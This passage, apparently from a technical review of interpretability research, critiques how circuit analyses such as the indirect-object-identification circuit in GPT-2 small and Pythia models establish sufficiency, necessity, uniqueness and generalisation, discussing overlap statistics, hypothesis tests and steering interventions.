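| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sheaves share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. The observed overlap is about twice that level, and the difference of 50 edges is far too large to be due to chance, although the researchers describe the overlap as close to chance. Without the penalty, two searches that differed only in their random seed overlapped by 18.5%.

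The sheaves overlap more in their components, at 64%. But they contain 68% and 73% of all components, so random selections of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%. On the other tasks, the penalty produced pairs of accurate sheaves with edge overlaps of 5% to 11%.

### Twenty sheaves and three edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues found 20 IOI sheaves, which averaged 99.6% accuracy and 929 edges. Together, the sheaves used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers take this as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core.

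The 11 edges common to all the sheaves suggest otherwise. Adding more sheaves can only shrink this set, so a small number was expected, but by chance it would almost certainly have been zero. The model also answered more than 90% of IOI prompts correctly with only these 11 edges. Sheaves that differ in hundreds of edges can therefore share a core that is enough to answer most of the prompts.

A chain of three edges within this core reached 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to the value input of head L10H7, and from that head to the output.

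L10H7 is surprising to find there because it is a negative name mover. In the full model, it attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. In the three-edge sheaf, its query and key receive no input, so it should attend equally to every token. It would then suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. This explanation is inferred from the head's connections, not measured. If it is right, the sheaf solves IOI by counting names, which the head does not do in the full model.

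The researchers also argue that none of the three edges is necessary. When they excluded all three, no search on mixed IOI prompts found a sheaf with accuracy above 80%, but searches on ABBA or BABA prompts alone did find sparse and accurate sheaves. However, prompts with only one name order are an easier task than IOI, because a sheaf could pick the name by its position without detecting the repetition.

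In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain because the edges form a chain, and cutting the last one already stops L10H7 from acting directly on the output.

### Does the model use these subgraphs?

The main objection to these results is that the search looks for subgraphs that can do the task when everything else is set to zero, and the model may not normally use them that way. With 32,491 edges to switch on or off and only two names to choose between, many combinations could work. The three-edge sheaf is probably an example of this problem.

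Chen, Jin and colleagues reply that their sheaves differ from backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. They argue that the sheaves are already active when the model runs normally, and that removing one destroys the behaviour. But nearly every edge carries some signal in every run, so the activity of a sheaf's edges does not show that the model combines them as the sheaf does.

The paper's own removal test is evidence against two independent mechanisms. Removing sheaf A leaves 1,193 of sheaf B's 1,289 edges in the model, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%. If B were a complete second mechanism, the model should still succeed, as it does in Wang and colleagues' example of two parallel circuits. Either B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or it works only when most of the model is switched off.

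The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how strict the test is. In another set of searches, the researchers replaced the missing edges with activations from corrupted prompts. The lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.06 when the circuits only had to choose the correct name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every next token. The researchers attribute the higher figure to edges that are irrelevant to the task but help match the full output. That may be part of the reason, but the stricter test also excludes circuits that reach the right name by a method the model does not use.

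One way to settle the question would be to compare each head's attention and output in the sheaf with its behaviour in an ordinary run. Another would be to run the whole model but replace the signals on one sheaf's edges with those from a prompt that has a different answer. If doing this for either sheaf changed the answer, but replacing the signals on only their shared edges did not, the case for two mechanisms would be much stronger.

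A sheaf should also reproduce the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts in which both names occurred twice. A sheaf that only counts names should perform little better than chance on these prompts, even if it performs well on ordinary ones.

### A counting argument

Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect several circuits. They assume that each edge adds a fixed vector to the model's output, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' vectors. There are vastly many ways to choose *s* edges from *E*, here the number of edges, but the sums all lie within a limited range. Dividing this range into cells of width δ guarantees that at least two choices fall into the same cell if

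$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^D$$

where *B* is the largest possible size of an entry in an edge's vector and *D* is the number of output values to match across all prompts. Two circuits in the same cell have nearly the same effect. If the model's preferred answer leads by a wide enough margin, small errors do not change it. A stronger version of the condition guarantees a pair with low overlap.

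The proof assumes that each edge makes a fixed contribution. This is a reasonable approximation for small changes, but the search removes 97% of the edges, which is a very large change. The proof also leaves out the normalisation layers.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of prompts grows. The proof uses one edge per head or MLP, which makes 156 edges in GPT-2 small and at most about 6 × 10<sup>45</sup> ways to choose a given number of them. If each prompt has one logit difference, with its range divided into 100 cells, 23 prompts give 10<sup>46</sup> cells, which is too many to guarantee that two circuits share one.

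Sharing a cell also shows only that two circuits resemble each other. Both could be equally wrong, so the proof has to assume separately that they are close to the full model. The argument makes it plausible that several circuits exist, but it does not establish this for IOI.

### What low overlap can show about two prompts

Differences between per-prompt graphs are harder to interpret when more than one circuit can explain the same prompt. Suppose a computation has ten steps, each with two interchangeable edges, and a search keeps one edge per step at random. Two runs on the same prompt would typically share five edges out of 15 distinct ones, an overlap of 0.33. Graphs from two different prompts could therefore overlap by only 0.33 even if the mechanism is the same for both.

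For single prompts, the right baseline is therefore the overlap between circuits found by repeated searches on one prompt, with different seeds or a different testing order. The 4.1% from the penalised search is not a fair baseline, because ordinary methods do not try to avoid earlier circuits. The 18.5% from different seeds is closer to what an ordinary search would give, but it comes from a whole dataset and applies only to that method and task.

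A method that returns the same graph every time can also miss alternative circuits. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues, simple edge attribution patching misses both edges of an OR gate, because changing either one alone has almost no effect. If both edges are active on one prompt and only one is active on another, the method could find neither edge on the first prompt and the active one on the second. The graphs would differ even though the receiving component does the same thing. EAP-IG should have this problem less often, because it also measures gradients between the clean and corrupted prompts.

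Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that circuit searches sample from a class of equivalent subgraphs. In support, they swapped internal activations between prompts with common and rare tokens in their copying task and found that the representations were interchangeable. Such swaps, or tests of whether one prompt's circuit works on another, provide evidence that measuring the overlap between circuits cannot. For example, one prompt's agreement circuit reversed GPT-2 small's preference on another prompt, which interchangeable edges alone would not explain.

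## What does it take to show that a circuit implements a behaviour?

The statement that 26 heads implement IOI in GPT-2 small combines at least seven claims. Each needs its own test, and differences between prompts affect each one differently:

| Claim | Test | How differences between prompts matter |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit is sufficient on the tested prompts | Ablate everything else and measure faithfulness | Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average |
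| It is necessary | Ablate the circuit and compare with ablating random parts | Other parts may take over on some prompts but not on others |
| It recurs on each prompt | Extract per-prompt graphs and measure reuse | The circuit may combine parts that no single prompt uses together |
| It extends to new wordings | Test it on templates that played no part in finding it | A new wording can change the cue or move it to another token |
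| It is specific to the task | Ablate it and measure performance on other tasks | Prompts for different tasks may share an answer format |
| It is the only such circuit | Repeat the search with other seeds and testing orders | Interchangeable edges can look like a difference between prompts |
| Its parts have the stated functions | Change the information a part should carry and check the predicted effect | A head may respond to different signals on different prompts |

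Evidence for one claim about a circuit is often weak evidence for another. Li and Subramani's component circuits recurred but were not specific, and the reverse was true of their neuron circuits. Rai and colleagues' circuit for a mixture of two tasks was faithful to both tasks but did not represent a single mechanism.

Researchers often infer a head's function from where it attends, but this can be misleading, so the inferred function needs to be tested. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave Pythia 1B prompts that state where two people live and then ask about one of them. Xu selected five heads for their attention to the correct city. Ablating all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and ablating any one of them also improved performance. The heads attended almost as much to the wrong city, and four of them mainly attended to the first token. In OLMo 1B,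 the same selection method returned three heads that helped performance, one that harmed it and one with almost no effect.

### Three strict tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) develops statistical tests for whether a circuit is sufficient, necessary and free of superfluous edges. Three of the tests give criteria for an ideal circuit.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on each prompt. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the hypothesis is

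$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \varepsilon$$

With ε at 0.1, the circuit should score higher than the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The circuit fails if the data clearly contradict this.

The independence test removes the circuit and scores what is left of the model. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, this score should be statistically independent of the full model's score across prompts. Shi and colleagues measure dependence with a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships, and compare its value with those they get after shuffling the scores between prompts.

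The minimality test identifies edges that a circuit could do without. To get examples of useless edges for comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They do this thousands of times. An edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the effect of removing it is clearly not above the 90th percentile of these reference effects.

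They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known in advance. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
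| Docstring, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues also used two looser tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The results suggest that the IOI and greater-than circuits aren't arbitrary, despite their failures. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random sets of the same size from the rest of the model.

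But the circuits contain unnecessary edges. The researchers could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

The damage from removing a circuit is also hard to interpret. For IOI and greater-than, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing the entire model's activations. This did not happen when the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough on its own to judge a circuit.

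### What a pass can hide

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but doesn't measure by how much. Suppose half the prompts are ABBA and half are BABA, and the circuit's logit difference is 2 higher than the model's on every ABBA prompt and 2 lower on every BABA prompt. This circuit passes perfectly because it scores higher than the model on exactly half the prompts, while a circuit that is 0.001 too low on every prompt fails. The squared difference on each prompt, which Shi and colleagues use in their looser tests, would correctly rank the second circuit as closer to the model.

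The independence test has a similar problem. If the rest of the model still scores exactly 3 in favour of the right name on every prompt, that score is constant and therefore independent of the full model's score. The circuit would pass even though the rest of the model produces the behaviour without it.

Mixing templates can also make a good circuit fail. One template might raise the scores of both the full model and the remainder for reasons unrelated to the task. The two scores would then be related across the whole dataset, even if they were independent within each template.

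Passing either test means only that the data did not contradict the hypothesis, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real defect.

The tests also do not cover the other five claims in the first table. Some of these would be easy to test. Running the equivalence test separately on ABBA and BABA prompts would reveal the flaw in the example circuit, and running it on templates that the search never used would test whether the circuit extends to new wordings. Testing specificity requires other tasks, and testing uniqueness requires repeated searches. Testing function requires a hypothesis about what each part does, which a list of edges does not provide.

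### Which prompts should one circuit explain?

If a circuit works on some prompts and not on others, researchers can either look for a better circuit or narrow the claim. Several recent papers argue for narrowing it, but they disagree about how.

Franco and colleagues analyse circuits by prompt family and choose one prompt's graph to represent each family. We can learn little about a new prompt from such a graph unless we know which family the prompt belongs to. Wu and colleagues point out that there is still no principled way to tell which templates use the same circuit.

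Rai and colleagues argue that a circuit should describe a mechanism, so its scope should be the prompts that rely on the same computation, not a task that researchers defined in advance. They say a task circuit may mix several algorithms that researchers then have to disentangle, and that averaging across prompts may only partly recover a mechanism that few prompts use. They also cite earlier evidence that models use more than one mechanism for arithmetic, for recalling facts and for closing brackets in code.

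This proposal fits the word "implements" best because it ties the circuit to a computation rather than a label. But it risks circularity, because if researchers group prompts by their edge scores, the groups will tend to have different edges whether or not the model computes anything differently. The circuits therefore have to behave differently on new prompts, and researchers still have to work out what the prompts in each group have in common. Rai and colleagues' own clustering method did this reliably only for the clearest differences.

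Wu and colleagues doubt that a complete task circuit is achievable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also see the models' dependence on templates as a weakness. A person can solve every version of a task with one algorithm, so a model that uses several has learned a longer solution than necessary. They suggest instead defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, which is close to Rai and colleagues' position.

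Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting a distribution over possible circuits, because a single circuit doesn't show how much the result depends on the data and settings. The circuits from their resampled datasets are a first approximation of this distribution. A full distribution would give a probability for each graph, which is more informative than a probability for each edge. For example, if edges A and B each appear in half of the circuits, they might always appear together, or they might never appear together, which would suggest that they are alternatives.

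Even a full distribution of circuits would not explain why they differ. Circuits A and B could be interchangeable on every prompt, or half the prompts could need A and the other half B. Méloux and colleagues accept that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally valid, and they call for methods that separate estimation error from real changes in the mechanism. Reporting one distribution per prompt family would help.

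Li and Subramani instead suggest studying the parts that many tasks share. They mostly treat low specificity as a problem, but they note that reusable parts may help models generalise, for instance by applying the same retrieval operation in new contexts. Studying these parts would be worthwhile, though it would explain how a model processes text in general and not what distinguishes IOI from addition. Li and Subramani also ask whether a circuit should be a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that varies with the input.

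### Can the algorithm stay the same when the heads change?

The best defence of task-level claims is that they describe an algorithm rather than a fixed set of heads. On this view, two prompts or two models can use different heads and still solve IOI with the same algorithm.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160M, individual heads often changed roles. One head in the fifth layer became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. As heads lost such roles, other heads took them over, and the model's performance remained stable.

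To test whether the algorithm also remained stable, they divided it into three steps. Heads that detect repetition inform the inhibition heads, the inhibition heads steer the name movers, and the name movers produce the answer together with copy-suppression heads, which make repeated words less likely. For each step, they measured

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads with the stated role}}{\text{effect of ablating every part that could act at that step}}$$

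Suppose blocking the inhibition heads' signals to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and blocking all signals to the name movers lowers it by 2. The inhibition heads' share of the effect is then 60%. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the measured shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles.

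This is a real test, because the shares would have fallen if the model had switched to another method. But a share of 50% leaves half of a step unexplained, and the circuits differed. Unlike the larger models' circuits, Pythia-160M's had no duplicate-name heads. The copy-suppression heads in Pythia helped by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 small lower the right name's score. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more algorithms, and that they studied only one family of models.

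They varied the training stage and model size but not the prompt wording. Researchers could use their method to test the defence across prompts by calculating the three shares separately for each prompt family.

Xu tested IOI in three models with about a billion active parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Xu selected four types of head by their attention patterns and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy, here the share of prompts on which the right name is the most likely next token, changed by the following number of percentage points:

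| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model, which is difficult to reconcile with a single algorithm. Several details make the conflict less clear:

- Accuracy misses some effects. Ablating the inhibition heads in OLMoE hardly changed its accuracy but lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.
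- Groups can matter together. When Xu ablated the name movers and inhibition heads in Pythia at the same time, the logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model preferred the wrong name.
- Attention does not distinguish a head that promotes "Mary" from one that suppresses it. Xu's name movers may include both types, whereas Tigges and colleagues also required each head to help the model when intact.
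- Xu found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, although other studies found that it does well on IOI. The reason for this difference is unclear.

The role of Pythia's previous-token heads is the hardest result to explain. In the standard account, they help induction heads detect the repeated name, but ablating the induction heads lowered accuracy by only one point. Ablating the previous-token heads had no effect on Pythia's accuracy on the greater-than task, so they are not essential for every task. Xu suggests that they help encode the answer before the later heads read it.

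### When does the defence become unfalsifiable?

Defenders of a proposed circuit can explain away almost any unwelcome result. If a head stops mattering, another may have taken over its role. If a whole step seems to be missing, the model may perform it differently. These explanations are sometimes right, but a claim that is compatible with every possible result does not explain how the model works.

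A description of an algorithm can fit more than one mechanism, most easily when it just restates the task. "Find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other" describes what any system has to achieve to solve ordinary IOI prompts. It also roughly fits a subgraph that counts names and suppresses the more frequent one, although GPT-2 small may not work that way.

GPT-2 small seems to use different signals to find the correct name on ABBA and BABA prompts. Saying that the algorithm is the same because both cases involve "identifying the right name" would remove most of the claim's content, since the IOI circuit was supposed to explain how the model identifies the name.

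A testable claim about how a circuit implements a behaviour has to specify the intermediate results, such as "John is the repeated name", and how to recognise the parts that carry them. Researchers should choose those parts on one set of prompts and test them on another, having set in advance the minimum share of the effect that the parts must account for. They also need prompts on which a rival algorithm would give a different answer. Prompts that repeat both names are useful because a model that only detects repetition should do poorly on them.

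Copying signals between prompt families would be a more direct test. If the inhibition heads represent "avoid John" in the same way on ABBA and BABA prompts, copying their output from one family to the other should steer the name movers as predicted. If this fails, the two families might still go through similar steps, but they do not share an interchangeable mechanism.

### Steering and editing on new prompts

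The difference matters in practice because people who use a circuit to control a model will apply it to prompts they have not tested. For example, the agreement circuit failed when Wu and colleagues used it on another prompt, "The teachers the parent", in GPT-2 small. They started with the activations from the corrupted version of this prompt and passed the clean prompt's signals only through the circuit's edges.

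They describe this as a patch that should have encouraged plural verbs but encouraged singular ones. For the prompts they list, the direction seems reversed, because "The teachers the parent" takes a singular verb and its corrupted version, "The teachers the parents", takes a plural one. Either way, the borrowed circuit gave a preference of −0.22 for the intended verbs.

The result may not be a reversal, because the corrupted prompt should itself favour the unintended verbs. Wu and colleagues do not report that prompt's score. If it was already about −0.22, the patch did nothing. If it was closer to zero, the patch pushed the model in the wrong direction. Either would be a failure for someone trying to steer the model, but only the second would make its behaviour worse. One pair of prompts cannot show how often either happens.

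Wu and colleagues suggest using the overlap between templates' circuits to judge how far to trust an intervention. Testing the intervention on other templates is probably better, since overlap predicted transfer poorly in Rai and colleagues' comparisons, but it doesn't show whether the intervention works on untested templates.

Edits can also affect unrelated behaviour. Some methods edit a fact by modifying particular weight matrices, and Li and Subramani warn that many tasks may depend on the same matrices. They cite 2023 studies which found that locating the parts involved in a fact does not straightforwardly show where to edit it, and that edits can change more than the intended fact. Their warning applies less to methods that change one direction in a model's activations, because these leave the rest of the component's output intact.

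Interventions can work on new prompts when researchers match parts by function. For example, intervening on Birardi and Paulo's feature groups could often replace one state's capital with another's. This is evidence that the interventions generalise to new facts more than to new wordings, and each success rate is for the best of several settings.

To test an edit convincingly, researchers would fix the edit's settings in advance, then apply it to new wordings and unrelated tasks. For a patch like Wu and colleagues', they would also report the score before the patch, with the patch, and with all the clean signals restored. Those three scores would distinguish a patch that has no effect from one that does harm.
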